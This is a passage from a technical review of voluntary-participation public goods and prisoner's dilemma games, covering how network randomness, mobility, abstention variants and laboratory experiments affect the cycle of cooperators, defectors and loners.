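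Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák, in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, made the same comparison for plain rock-paper-scissors, where the winner of each pair takes over the loser's site regardless of the other neighbours. The table shows the amount of randomness at which the behaviour changed, with a temptation to defect of b = 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Permanent partners: oscillations above Q = | Temporary partners: oscillations above P = | Temporary partners: strategies die out above P = |
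|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary prisoner's dilemma | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.086 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.170 |

(Szabó and Vukov also print 0.021 for the 0.086 in the last column, but that can't be right, because they show a lasting oscillation at P = 0.03.)

With permanent partners, neither game has a second threshold in these simulations. The oscillations grow with Q but stay bounded even when every link is random. Szolnoki and Szabó, in *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, likewise report that the size of the oscillations approaches a fixed value. But at higher temptations, the oscillations in the prisoner's dilemma can end in extinction even with permanent partners.

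A lower temptation makes the population less sensitive to randomness. With 3% random partners, the shares stayed steady up to b = 1.38 if the partners were permanent and up to b = 1.20 if they were temporary. On the fully random graph of the earlier study, oscillations began only at b = 1.485. The exploited cooperator's extra loss of 0.1 probably explains why oscillations began at a lower b here despite far fewer random links.

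### How distant regions fall into step

Waves in distant parts of a lattice stay out of step because changes spread slowly. Szabó and Fáth report that in plain rock-paper-scissors, the border between two strategies advances about one site per Monte Carlo step, and a site typically keeps its strategy for only about two steps. On a lattice 1,000 sites wide, a border therefore needs some 500 steps to travel halfway across, and by then each site has gone through the cycle dozens of times. Chance events destroy any common timing, so the total number of sites with each strategy stays steady.

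Long links let regions influence one another without this delay. Suppose defectors are slightly more common than usual in the whole population. More of the long links then lead to defectors, who can spread to distant regions where cooperators are still common. Those regions move on to the defector stage sooner than they would alone, so they catch up with the rest. Soon loners are replacing defectors almost everywhere at once. In Szabó and Vukov's simulations, one full oscillation of the population took about 50 Monte Carlo steps.

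Random links can do this even when they make up only 2% of all links, because each player has four links. About 8% of players therefore have at least one random partner, and most players are within two or three sites of such a player.

Large swings can eliminate a strategy because each one becomes rare at some point in the cycle. With temporary partners and P above 0.086, the swings grew until one strategy disappeared, which ended the cycle. Defectors were never the first to disappear, so each run ended with either defectors or loners, as on the fully random graph. Loners survived more often as P increased. In the example with b = 1.5, replacing 10% of partners with temporary strangers was enough to leave only loners, the same outcome as in a well-mixed population.

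### Why temporary partners do more damage

With permanent partners, a strategy can spread only to players linked to someone who already uses it, so a player whose partners all share its strategy keeps it. A temporary partner can introduce a strategy anywhere, even in the middle of a large block of players who all use another. Szabó and Vukov point out that this helps some invaders much more than others. A defector that appears among cooperators earns a high payoff immediately, and a loner among defectors also does better than its neighbours. A single cooperator among loners gains nothing because it has nobody to cooperate with. Temporary links therefore speed up two of the three steps in the cycle but not the third, in which cooperators replace loners.

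Temporary links also remove a penalty on defection. When a defector's permanent partner copies it, the defector loses a cooperator to exploit, and the two then earn nothing from each other. If a stranger copies the defector through a temporary link, the defector keeps its old partners. And when a defector deep inside a block of defectors copies a distant cooperator, its neighbors briefly profit from exploiting the new cooperator.

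Both kinds of randomness lowered the population's average income because cooperators lost more than defectors gained. Permanent random links make the borders between strategies longer and more ragged, which gives defectors more cooperators to exploit.

### Added links and well-connected players

A small-world network has mostly local links, plus a few long ones that put any two players within a few steps of each other. In 2005, Wu, Xu and colleagues studied a version that adds long links instead of replacing local ones, in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks*. Each of 40,000 players kept its four lattice neighbours and, for each of those four links, gained a random partner with probability Q. The game was again pairwise, with σ = 0.3.

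They found strong oscillations only at very low temptation, such as b = 1.02, and with many added links, such as Q = 0.5. At b = 1.56 and the same Q, the shares changed only a little. In Szabó and Vukov's 2004 study, by contrast, raising the temptation produced the oscillations.

The rules for changing strategy probably account for the difference. Players chose whom to copy from among their neighbours and themselves, with probabilities proportional to average payoffs. If a player and all its neighbours had the same strategy and the same payoff, the player could also switch spontaneously. Under the formula for these switches, a defector can only become a loner, so large blocks of defectors broke up almost as soon as they formed. Wu and colleagues argue that a high temptation made such blocks form and dissolve quickly, which kept the defectors' share within narrow limits. At low temptation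 on a highly random network, blocks formed less easily, so the defectors' share could rise or fall for longer before reversing.

At b = 1.02, participation was highest near Q = 0.1, where the network combined tight local neighbourhoods with short paths between distant players. Loners were the majority when the network was much more random. Wu and colleagues added spontaneous switches and also changed the copying rule, the number of partners and the timing of updates, so their results can't show how added links compare with rewired ones. They do show that random links need not synchronise a population if defectors surrounded by other defectors quickly stop defecting.

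In a scale-free network, most players have few partners and a few have very many. Rong, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary prisoners dilemma game with voluntary participation on regular lattices*, found cyclic dominance on lattices but not on scale-free networks, where loners could not coexist with either cooperators or defectors. A higher income for loners still reduced the average shares of cooperators and defectors, and a higher temptation increased those of defectors and loners. If loners never coexist with the others, their intermediate average shares probably reflect how often runs ended in each outcome rather than a stable mixture.

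One possible reason for the missing cycle is that loners with many partners can earn high payoffs in a pairwise game. If players add up their payoffs, a loner with 100 partners and an income of 0.3 per encounter earns 30, while a cooperator with ten partners earns at most 10. In the public goods game, by contrast, a loner earns the same income however many neighbours it has.

### Random partners in the group game

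All these network results come from two-player games. Hauert notes that a lattice suppresses population-wide oscillations in the group game too. When all partners are random, the pairwise game always ends with loners, but in the group game with r above 2, all three strategies can persist on closed orbits in an infinite population. Masuda found that chance can still end the cycle in finite populations.

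Rewiring the lattice in the group game should therefore also lead to oscillations. Plain rock-paper-scissors supports this expectation, because it oscillates without any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The amount of rewiring needed is harder to predict. If players add up their payoffs from all the games they belong to, a random link to one partner also puts a player in a game with that partner's neighbours, so fewer random links might be enough.

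### Movement in the pairwise game

Players can also meet new partners by moving to empty sites. *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma* (Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2019) simulated this on square lattices 200 to 1,000 sites wide. After considering whether to copy a neighbour, a player could move to an empty site next to its own. It was more likely to move if its average payoff per encounter was below that of its neighbourhood, and it moved about half the time if the two were equal.

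They first filled every site, so that nobody could move. Under the usual noisy copying rule, all three strategies coexisted. When players copied only neighbours who earned more, cooperators died out in most cases, leaving a few isolated defectors among loners. Loners and their partners both earn σ from an encounter, so a defector surrounded by loners earns the same as they do. Under the noisy rule, players copy a neighbour with equal earnings half the time, which eventually removes the defector. Under the stricter rule, the defector stays and prevents clusters of cooperators from growing. Such ties matter less in the group game, since all three strategies survived in the 2003 simulations even though players never copied a neighbour who earned the same.

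Movement repaired the cycle in the pairwise game. Isolated defectors wandered until two of them met and earned nothing from each other. Loners then replaced them, and cooperators could spread among the loners. The outcome under noisy copying depended on the share of sites that players occupied:

| Occupied share | Usual outcome with moving players |
|---|---|
| 0.59 to 1 | All three strategies coexist |
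| 0.10 to 0.59 | Cooperators take over more easily as the lattice becomes emptier |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Either cooperators or loners take over |
| Below 0.05 | Loners take over |

Randomly placed players first form a connected cluster that spans the lattice at a density of 0.59, called the percolation threshold. Below this density, groups are mostly separate, and without movement the population soon froze in a pattern that depended on the starting positions. With movement, defectors could destroy one cluster of cooperators but have no path to the next. When the lattice was almost empty, cooperators met too rarely to form clusters.

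### Movement in the group game

In 2012, Zhong, Xu and colleagues studied moving players on a 200 by 200 lattice with Moore neighbourhoods in *Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games*. They used the payoffs, noise and cost of switching from the 2002 letter, but all players updated simultaneously. Loners moved with probability 0.1 per step. Cooperators and defectors had a smaller baseline probability of moving, between 0.01 and 0.1 in most simulations, and were more likely to move if their total payoff over recent steps was negative.

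In practice, this extra movement applied only to cooperators, because a defector's payoff can't fall below zero. At r = 2.5, a cooperator has a negative payoff when fewer than 40% of the participants in its group cooperate. It could then move away, leaving defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit.

Cooperation did best when density was low and players moved little. With r = 2.5 and a movement probability of 0.01, cooperators made up the entire population when players occupied 28% of the sites. Defectors also disappeared at lower densities, but some cooperators remained alone and became loners. At higher densities, defectors could reach new cooperators more easily, so cooperation declined and fluctuated more. With a movement probability of 0.1, the best density fell to 10%, and cooperators made up at most 86% of the population.

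Cooperators entered at r = 2 at all three densities for which Zhong and colleagues report thresholds, the same value of 1 + σ as on a full lattice. The loner-extinction threshold changed considerably:

| Occupied share | Movement probability | Loners die out above r ≈ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 6.5 |

The first three rows have the same density, so they show the effect of movement alone. More movement exposes cooperators to more defectors, so loners remain useful at higher returns. The effect of density is less surprising, because fuller lattices have larger groups. Zhong and colleagues estimate the threshold from the average group size, nine times the density, which gives 2.7 at a density of 0.3 and 7.2 at 0.8. This estimate captures the trend with density but leaves out movement.

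Valverde, da Silva and Stock (2016), in *Towards Rock-paper-scissors patterns in the Optional Public Goods Game under random mobility*, looked for oscillations of the whole population. The study appeared in a journal in 2017 as *Global oscillations in the Optional Public Goods Game under spatial diffusion*. Players moved without regard to payoffs. A player picked a neighbouring site at random and, if it was empty, moved there with probability p. If the site was occupied, the player copied the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had earned more. Valverde and colleagues varied density, r and p, and their main examples used values of p from 0.001 to 0.6.

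On a lattice 100 sites wide, the three strategies took turns being the most common when players were sparse and sufficiently mobile. At r = 5, this happened at a density of 0.4 even with p = 0.005, but not at a density of 0.6. Crowded lattices usually had steady mixtures, and no cycles appeared when r was below 2.

Their payoff formula may explain why sparse lattices produced cycles. The formula also applies to players without partners, so a cooperator who meets only a loner earns r − 1, or 4 at r = 5, and the loner copies it. A defector who meets only a loner earns 0 and copies the loner. When a cooperator and a defector meet alone, they play in the same game, so the defector earns 1 more and the cooperator copies it. Meetings between two isolated players therefore follow rock-paper-scissors whenever r exceeds 2. Under the standard rule, a solitary participant earns the loner's payoff σ,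 so the two meetings with loners would be ties. The simulations may therefore overstate how easily movement produces cycles in the usual game.

The paper defines ρ as the occupied share of the lattice but later treats 1 − ρ as the occupied share. Given this explanation, the first definition fits the results better, because isolated pairs are common only on sparse lattices.

The cycles became weaker on larger lattices. Valverde and colleagues measured the share of time covered by complete sequences in which each strategy took the lead. Summed over all densities, this share fell as the lattice grew from 100 to 500 sites wide. Part of the decline may come from the measure, because it counts even small changes of lead, and chance causes more of these in small populations. But distant regions should also fall out of step on a large lattice if players move only one site at a time. With p = 0.5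 on a nearly empty lattice, a player needs roughly 5,000 steps to drift 50 sites and 125,000 to drift 250, while the simulations typically ran for 10,000 steps. Slow local movement therefore synchronises a large population much less effectively than a few long links do.

### Changing groups without moving

Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, simulated players who stay on their sites but change the group they play with. The model has only cooperators and defectors, so it shows how changing partners affects cooperators without help from loners, but not what happens to the three-way cycle.

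A fixed share of the players were "roaming agents", who each chose a new group with probability 1/2 after every round. In one version they chose from nearby players, and in another from the entire population. When players could choose up to six or eight partners from anywhere, cooperation was more common with 10% roaming players than with none. With 40%, cooperation increased more slowly with r than it did without roaming. The benefit was smaller or absent when players chose only from their neighbourhood, and the effect of roaming was also weaker when players updated one at a time.

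Some changes of partner can thus help cooperators in a compulsory game. In a voluntary game, they could synchronise the cycle of strategies and put one at risk of dying out, so the share of roaming players that Miszczak found best for cooperators may not be best when loners are present.

### How much disorder cooperation can withstand

In the pairwise game at b = 1.5, strategy shares stop being steady once 1% to 2% of partners are random, but cooperators survive any amount of permanent rewiring. With temporary partners, cooperation disappears once they replace roughly a tenth of the usual ones. A large population whose members keep the same distant friends should therefore sustain cooperation better than one whose members keep meeting strangers.

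There is no comparable limit on random links for the group game, but Zhong and colleagues' results give some idea of how much movement cooperators tolerate. According to the curves they fitted at r = 2.5, raising the movement probability from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces cooperators from about 88% to 50% of the population at a density of 0.3, and from 47% to 40% at a density of 0.7. Cooperation is therefore less common on a crowded lattice, but also less sensitive to movement. Zhong and colleagues also turned participants into loners with a probability of 0.001 per step, so loners could never disappear for good. Without this rule, larger fluctuations could have eliminated the loners, leaving only cooperators and defectors.

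## Different terms for staying out

In the original model, loners stay out of every game, always earn σ and have no effect on the pool. Real people who decline to take part may sometimes join, abandon a partner, or help or damage the project they didn't join. Cooperation survives in many variants that allow such behavior, and some of these variants strengthen it. Cooperation tends to fail when staying out gives a lower payoff than defecting among defectors, or a higher payoff than cooperating at the edge of a cluster.

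### Staying out part of the time

In *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention*, Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues (2018) gave each player on a 102 by 102 lattice one of nine probabilities of abstaining, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. Each player was also either a cooperator or a defector, and a player who copied a neighbour took on both its strategy and its abstention probability. The payoffs were those of the 2002 voluntary prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation to defect b between 1 and 2, except that the loner's payoff σ was 0.4 per encounter.

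Cardinot and colleagues compared this game with one where nobody abstained and with the usual game with loners, where each player abstains always or never. They counted a cooperator who abstains half the time as half a cooperator. By this measure, partial abstention led to the most cooperation, both when all players copied their best neighbour simultaneously and when they updated one at a time. Pure loners died out in most cases with b below 1.9 and σ below 0.8.

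Partial abstention reduces a cooperator's losses to defectors but also its gains from other cooperators. A cooperator who abstains half the time earns an average of 0.2 from a defector who always plays, instead of 0, and 0.7 from a cooperator who always plays, instead of 1. But with any fixed set of neighbours, a player's average payoff changes linearly with its own probability of abstaining, so either never abstaining or always abstaining does at least as well as anything in between. The benefit must therefore come from how the population changes over time. Cardinot and colleagues suggest that partial abstention protects cooperators in the first rounds, before they have formed clusters. Later, it prevents them from taking over, and they coexist with defectors.

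The comparison with pure loners is less convincing when players update one at a time, because they copied only neighbours who had earned more. Under this rule, as in the later study of moving players, isolated defectors can survive among pure loners, whose payoff they match, and block cooperators. This tie occurs only if the neighbours always abstain, so some of the advantage of partial abstention may come from removing it.

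Players can also miss games for reasons unrelated to their payoffs. *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (2017) models a population without spatial structure in which cooperators and defectors are equally likely to be absent. The function F(z) from the exact theory implies that, with N = 5, r = 3 and the standard payoffs, an absence rate above 46% would give cooperators a permanent advantage, rather than the temporary one they have with loners.

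*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) reports an even larger benefit when players can sit out one round of a repeated game and return later. Cooperation was almost complete in situations where it was low in both repeated compulsory games and one-shot voluntary games, and it fell sharply when players could no longer opt out. However, unlike the original loner, these players could respond to earlier rounds.

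### Staying out when others defect

*Benefits of tolerance in public goods games* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2015) added "tolerant" players to the lattice game with cooperators, defectors and loners. A tolerant player contributes if its group has fewer than H defectors and otherwise stays out for a payoff of σ = 1. In either case, it pays a cost γ to inspect the group.

With H = 2, tolerant players can coexist with defectors without help from loners, because defection is advantageous only while it is rare. Suppose r = 2.7 and a group has four tolerant players and one defector. The defector earns 2.16 and the tolerant players earn 1.16 each, before the cost of inspection. If one of the tolerant players becomes a defector, the other three withdraw and earn 1 each, while the two defectors earn nothing.

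This also changes the players' average income. With ordinary loners, it stays near σ until the loners die out, but with moderately tolerant players and γ = 0.04, it comes close to r − 1, the income under full cooperation. The gain is largest at low r. However, tolerant players must know how many defectors are in the group before they decide, whereas the original model was meant for players who lack this information.

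When inspection costs too much, tolerant players disappear and the ordinary voluntary game remains. Cooperators then need r above 2.19, not the usual 1 + σ = 2. The payoff rule probably explains the difference. Szolnoki and Chen don't multiply a lone contribution, so a cooperator surrounded by loners earns 0 instead of σ from that game, which makes it harder for cooperators to spread into areas occupied by loners.

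Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, let players with different levels of tolerance compete. Pure loners survived only at fairly low r, either alone or in the usual three-way cycle. At other settings, players who stayed out only under certain conditions replaced them. At r = 2.97 and γ = 0.35, players who tolerated no defectors and players who tolerated one could together eliminate defection. Neither type could do this alone, and on small lattices one of them often died out too early. For some nearby settings, simulations on 500 by 500 sites never reached this outcome, while those on 6,000 by 6,000 sites always did.

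### A milder dilemma

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Cooperating is therefore the better reply to a defector, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners* uses these payoffs, where u is a cost ratio between 0 and 1 that rises with the cost of shovelling:

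| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 − u | σ |
| Defector | 1 + u | 0 | σ |
| Loner | σ | σ | σ |

As in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, loners in a well-mixed population don't affect whether cooperators or defectors do better. Cooperators settle at a share of 1 − u among participants, who then earn 1 − u² on average from one another. Loners disappear if this average is above σ and take over if it is below, so the three strategies never coexist. For σ = 0.5, the boundary is at u ≈ 0.71.

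On a 100 by 100 lattice, cooperators survived at every u and σ between 0 and 1. As u increased, the population changed from only cooperators, to cooperators and defectors, to all three strategies. Where all three coexisted, a higher σ led to more cooperators and fewer defectors.

The lattice helps because two players with the same strategy can have different neighbours and so earn different incomes. With u = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, participants in a well-mixed population would average 0.36 per encounter, so loners would take over. On the lattice, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three loners earns 2.5 from its four encounters, while a loner earns 2, so even a pair of cooperators can spread. A defector with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours earns 1.8, so loners can replace it. This can start the same kind of cycle as in the public goods game.

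Loners also survived at lower costs on the lattice than in a well-mixed population. With σ = 0.5, they coexisted with cooperators and defectors at u = 0.65 but vanished within about 100 Monte Carlo steps at u = 0.55. The boundary roughly matches the point where cooperators in the game without loners fall below 29% of the population. In a well-mixed population, cooperators are more common at the same cost, so they fall below 29% only at u ≈ 0.71.

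### When a loner's partner gets nothing

In these pairwise games, a loner earns σ and guarantees its partner the same. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who exits still earns σ but the partner earns nothing.

All three strategies could still coexist on the lattice, but only with a modest exit payoff σ. At b = 1.4, defectors took over if σ was zero or negative, the three strategies coexisted up to about σ = 0.49, and only exiters remained when σ was above 0.52. The payoff of a cooperator at the corner of a cluster, with two cooperating neighbours and two exiters, helps explain the upper limit. It earns 2, while an exiter earns 4σ, so the cooperator earns less once σ exceeds 0.5. If exiters' partners also received σ, the cooperator would earn 2 + 2σ, which is more than the exiter earns for every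 σ below 1.

Between 0.49 and 0.52, exiters eliminated the defectors, and the few remaining cooperators then took over. Shen and colleagues tried to exclude effects of population size, but they typically simulated only about 5,000 players. Defectors can die out by chance in such a small population, so this narrow range of full cooperation needs confirmation on a larger lattice.

Takesue (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt games*, studied a similar problem in a milder dilemma. Players can solve a shared problem together, leave it to someone else, or protect only themselves, as when people move away from a flood-prone area instead of helping to prevent floods. Solving the problem gives both players a benefit B and costs 1 each if they share the work, or 2 if one does it alone. The individual solution costs k, between 1 and 2, and always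 yields B − k. It does nothing for the partner. (The name "stag hunt" refers to the choice between a joint project and a safer individual one.)

In a well-mixed population, universal use of the individual solution is always stable. A mixture of cooperators and defectors is also stable if (B − 1)(k − 1) exceeds 1, which means its members earn more than B − k, the payoff from the individual solution. The three strategies coexist only on the lattice, and raising k doesn't always help cooperation. With B = 2.1, Takesue found coexistence at k = 1.52, almost universal use of the individual solution at k = 1.64, and coexistence again at k = 1.76.

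At k = 1.52, the individual solution nearly eliminates defectors, so some clusters of cooperators survive and expand. At k = 1.64, enough defectors remain to destroy the clusters, and the defectors then disappear too. At k = 1.76, cooperators spread quickly enough to sustain the usual cycle.

The payoffs fit this explanation. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and two who use the individual solution earns 2.4, slightly more than the 2.32 from the individual solution at k = 1.52. A cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1.4, which is more than the individual solution yields only when k exceeds 1.75. Above that value, even a pair of cooperators can expand.

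### Helping or harming the pool

In *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024), each non-participant changes the amount the participants share by e, which can be positive or negative. For example, someone who uses a private boat might still help maintain the village bridge, or might damage it. The population is well mixed, with N = 5 and r = 3.

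Help from non-participants can undermine cooperation because defectors share it. Defectors and non-participants can then coexist, with non-participants making up σ/(σ + e) of the population. Since cooperators and defectors receive the same help, F(z) still applies, and cooperators can enter this mixture only if non-participants make up at least 46% of it. This requires e to be below about 1.17σ, close to Khatun and colleagues' approximate condition that e must be smaller than σ.

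They also report that any harm to the pool prevents cooperation when mutations are rare, but this result seems to depend on an inconsistency in their payoff formula. Their rules give a solitary participant σ, but the formula also subtracts the damage from all four non-participants. If solitary participants received only σ, two cooperators who met among non-participants would earn 2 + 1.5e each. In one of the examples without cooperation, where σ = 0.5 and e = −0.8, they would each earn 0.8, so cooperators could still spread. The same correction would raise the limit on help to about 1.5σ.

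Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, give solitary participants only σ, but their model also includes punishers. These players contribute and pay 0.3 to reduce each defector's payoff by 1. The population is finite and well mixed, and mutations are rare. The table shows the results for r = 3:

| Effect of each non-participant | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
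|---|---|---|
| Harms the pool (e = −1) | Punishers prevail | Non-participants 85%, punishers 13% |
| No effect (e = 0) | Punishers 86% | Punishers 86% |
| Helps the pool (e = 1) | Defectors 100% | Punishers 88% |

Voluntary participation stops helping when defectors can earn enough from what non-participants provide. With e = 1, in a group of five where everyone else stays out, two defectors earn 1.5 each, three earn 0.67, four earn 0.25 and five earn nothing. The average of these four payoffs is 0.60, so the payoff for staying out must exceed about 0.6 to displace defectors. Song and colleagues report the same threshold for punishers to prevail. When the payoff for staying out is high enough, help from non-participants is useful. At σ = 1, it lowered the r that punishers needed from 2 to about 1.4, while equally large harm raised it to more than 3.

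Punishers in well-mixed populations often depend on loners to become established. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert and colleagues found that the population spent 72% of its time with punishers in the voluntary game, but all of its time with defectors in the compulsory one. The punishers' share of the time fell to 40% when they also fined people who stayed out. *Punish, but not too hard* reports that punishment can sustain cooperation on a lattice without loners. Neither that study nor *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013) includes loners in its model, so they can't show whether adding loners would help punishers further.

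### Which assumptions matter

Loners don't have to stay out of every game, but for the cycle to continue, they must earn more than defectors do once most cooperators are gone, and less than a few cooperators do when surrounded by people who stay out. The defectors' income includes any help from non-participants. In the original public goods game, a σ between 0 and r − 1 meets both conditions because loners neither add to the pool nor take from it, and a participant without partners still earns σ. If partners of non-participants get nothing, as in Shen and colleagues' game, the upper limit on σ falls to about half the income from mutual cooperation.

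The low average income in the original game depends on players not seeing who else is in the group before they join. Szolnoki and Chen's tolerant players can see this, and they keep most of the gains from cooperation. The limits on help and harm come from models of well-mixed populations and may differ on a lattice, where a cluster of cooperators has few non-participants in its groups.

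## Experiments with people and microbes

In a laboratory version of the voluntary game, people switched between cooperating, defecting and staying out in the order the theory predicts. Bacteria went through a similar cycle in shaken cultures. Neither experiment used a lattice, and no published experiment appears to have offered all three choices to people on a fixed network.

### The cycle among students

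Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the cycle with 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel (*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, 2003). Semmann's doctoral dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), gives the details.

Twenty groups of 14 students each played 57 rounds. In every round, a computer picked six of the 14 at random. Each of the six could take €1.25 and stay out, or join the game. Those who joined then decided whether to pay €1.25 into the pool, without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. A student who was the only one to join received €1.25, like a loner. In the model's terms, N was 6, r was 3.6 and σ was 1. Each euro a student contributed returned 60 cents to that student in a group of six, but €1.20 in a group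 of three.

The students sat between partitions and made their choices with silent switches. After each round, all 14 saw the choices and payoffs on a screen, but not who had made which choice. They did not know how many rounds there would be.

For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented results. Six groups saw mostly loners (79% on average), eight saw mostly cooperators (61%) and six saw mostly defectors (64%). A screen in the last condition might show four defectors, one cooperator and one loner. Each defector would have earned €0.90 and the loner €1.25, while the cooperator would have lost €0.35.

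In round eight, students most often made the predicted choice in all three conditions: cooperating after apparent loners, defecting after apparent cooperators, and staying out after apparent defectors. Semmann tested the 20 groups together and found that this pattern was unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.004). But only six students per group chose in that round, so the result is based on about 120 choices, or roughly 40 for each step of the cycle.

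In the other 50 rounds, players saw real results on the screen. Whenever the most common choice changed from one round to the next, Semmann noted which choice replaced it. The predicted successor took over significantly more often than the alternative (P < 0.001).

To make the cycle visible, Semmann aligned the 20 groups at the round in which a given strategy peaked, then averaged the next nine rounds. A strategy has to decline after its peak, but either of the other two could rise first, and it was again the predicted one that did. The groups stopped being synchronized within those ten rounds because their cycles differed in length.

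Sometimes a group skipped a step in the cycle. Seefeldt (2003), in *Aussteiger fördern die Kooperation*, a German magazine article based partly on an interview with Semmann, reports the researchers' explanation that some students had recognized the cycle and tried to play against it. They gained nothing, and the usual order returned. Players in the model can't anticipate others in this way.

Similar cycles can arise in games without loners. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found persistent cycles in a population of people who played ordinary rock-paper-scissors in random pairs.

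### Shares and incomes compared with the theory

The students' averages came fairly close to the exact theory for well-mixed populations, but differed from it in a consistent direction:

| | Theory | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | at least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Average income of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Average income of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |

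Defectors earned more than cooperators because too few students stayed out for the groups to shrink to the size at which cooperators earn as much as defectors. In the theory, the defectors' average lead depends only on the share of loners. With 33% loners, N = 6 and r = 3.6, the lead is 0.116 of a contribution, or about €0.14, which matches the difference between the defectors' €1.46 and the cooperators' €1.32. Semmann suggests instead that defectors profited from being rarer than expected. Their rarity can explain why participants earned more than loners, but not why defectors earned more than cooperators.

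The theory predicts about 42% loners, 22% cooperators and 36% defectors in the whole population. In the last 15 rounds, the students' shares were 32%, 29% and 39%. Semmann attributes the low share of loners to the students being less averse to risk than expected. Random choices could have had the same effect, because they push every share towards one third. Averages this close to one third provide little evidence about whether a cycle exists, so the case for it depends on the order of the changes.

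About 30% of all choices were contributions, and this share hardly changed over the last 30 rounds. Semmann and colleagues conclude that voluntary participation sustains cooperation "at a substantial level", in contrast to ordinary public goods experiments, where contributions usually fall to almost nothing. However, they ran no groups with compulsory participation, so the experiment can't measure how much the option to stay out affected cooperation.

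The groups were also small enough that strategies could have disappeared by chance if the students had only copied one another. In Masuda's simulations, populations of 200 usually lost two of the three strategies. Fourteen students kept using all three for 50 rounds, probably because a person can return to a strategy that nobody else is using.

### People on fixed networks

*Freedom of choice adds value to public goods* (Shi, Romić and colleagues, 2020) came closest to putting people in the lattice game. In the experiment, 596 students in Kunming played overlapping group games with r = 4 on several networks, including a seven-by-seven lattice where each player belonged to five games, as in the strict version of the model. But "not participating" meant free riding, because students who contributed nothing still received a share of their neighbours' pools.

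When a contribution was automatically split among all five pools, about half the students contributed. When contributors could decide which pools to support, more than 80% contributed from the first round. The type of network had little effect on initial participation. In *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025), people in groups of six could cut their ties to one another to avoid particular partners, unlike loners, who leave the game for a fixed income.

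Experiments without an exit option can still test whether fixed neighbours help cooperators and whether people copy neighbours who earn more, two assumptions behind the lattice model. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) examined both in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, using data from 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds. Each group of 16 occupied a four-by-four lattice with wrapped edges, and each player made one choice for all four neighbours. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other ten the computer reshuffled everyone after each round.

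Fixed neighbours made no significant difference. Cooperation declined in both versions, and median earnings for the whole game were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. The lattice left little room for clusters, since no two players were more than four steps apart, but larger lattices have given similar results. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed people on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, and cooperation fell to around 20%, which is typical of public goods experiments without a lattice. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews this experiment and others on a lattice of 625 people and an irregular network of 604. Cooperation in these experiments dropped to about the level expected if everyone interacted with everyone.

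At least one experiment is an exception. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, people arranged in a ring paid 10 units per neighbour to give each neighbour a benefit, and fixed connections could sustain cooperation. Fixed neighbours can therefore help people cooperate, but less reliably than in the simulations.

### Do people copy better-earning neighbours?

In about 75% of decisions, players in the four-by-four experiment made the same choice as their highest-earning neighbour had made in the previous round. The highest earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be copying the best. Grujić and colleagues therefore recalculated the figure 10,000 times with randomly reassigned neighbours. The real figure was only slightly above the random ones, although the difference was statistically significant.

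The noisy copying rule did better in one respect. Grujić and colleagues compared each player with the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice, and found that players were more likely to switch when that neighbour had out-earned them by more. But players also switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, whereas in the lattice simulations such a player has no other choice to copy and never switches. These spontaneous switches became rarer during the game but remained common.

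A different rule, called moody conditional cooperation, depends on a player's own last choice. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but people who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. This rule does not involve comparing payoffs. Shi and colleagues found a simpler pattern in their group games with equally split contributions. About 60% of students contributed after all four neighbours had done so, compared with 30% to 40% after none had.

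Grujić and colleagues then simulated all three rules, fitted to the players' behaviour. Fixed neighbours did not increase cooperation under any rule, even in much larger populations. Under the two copying rules, spontaneous switches broke up clusters of cooperators before they could grow.

This is a serious problem for applying the lattice thresholds to people, because the simulations behind them had few or no spontaneous switches. It is less of a problem for the cycle, because Semmann's students didn't need clusters. Their r was well above 2, so small groups were enough to make cooperation profitable. Loners might also help clusters recover on a lattice, but experiments without an exit option can't test that.

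### When an exit option helps and when it doesn't

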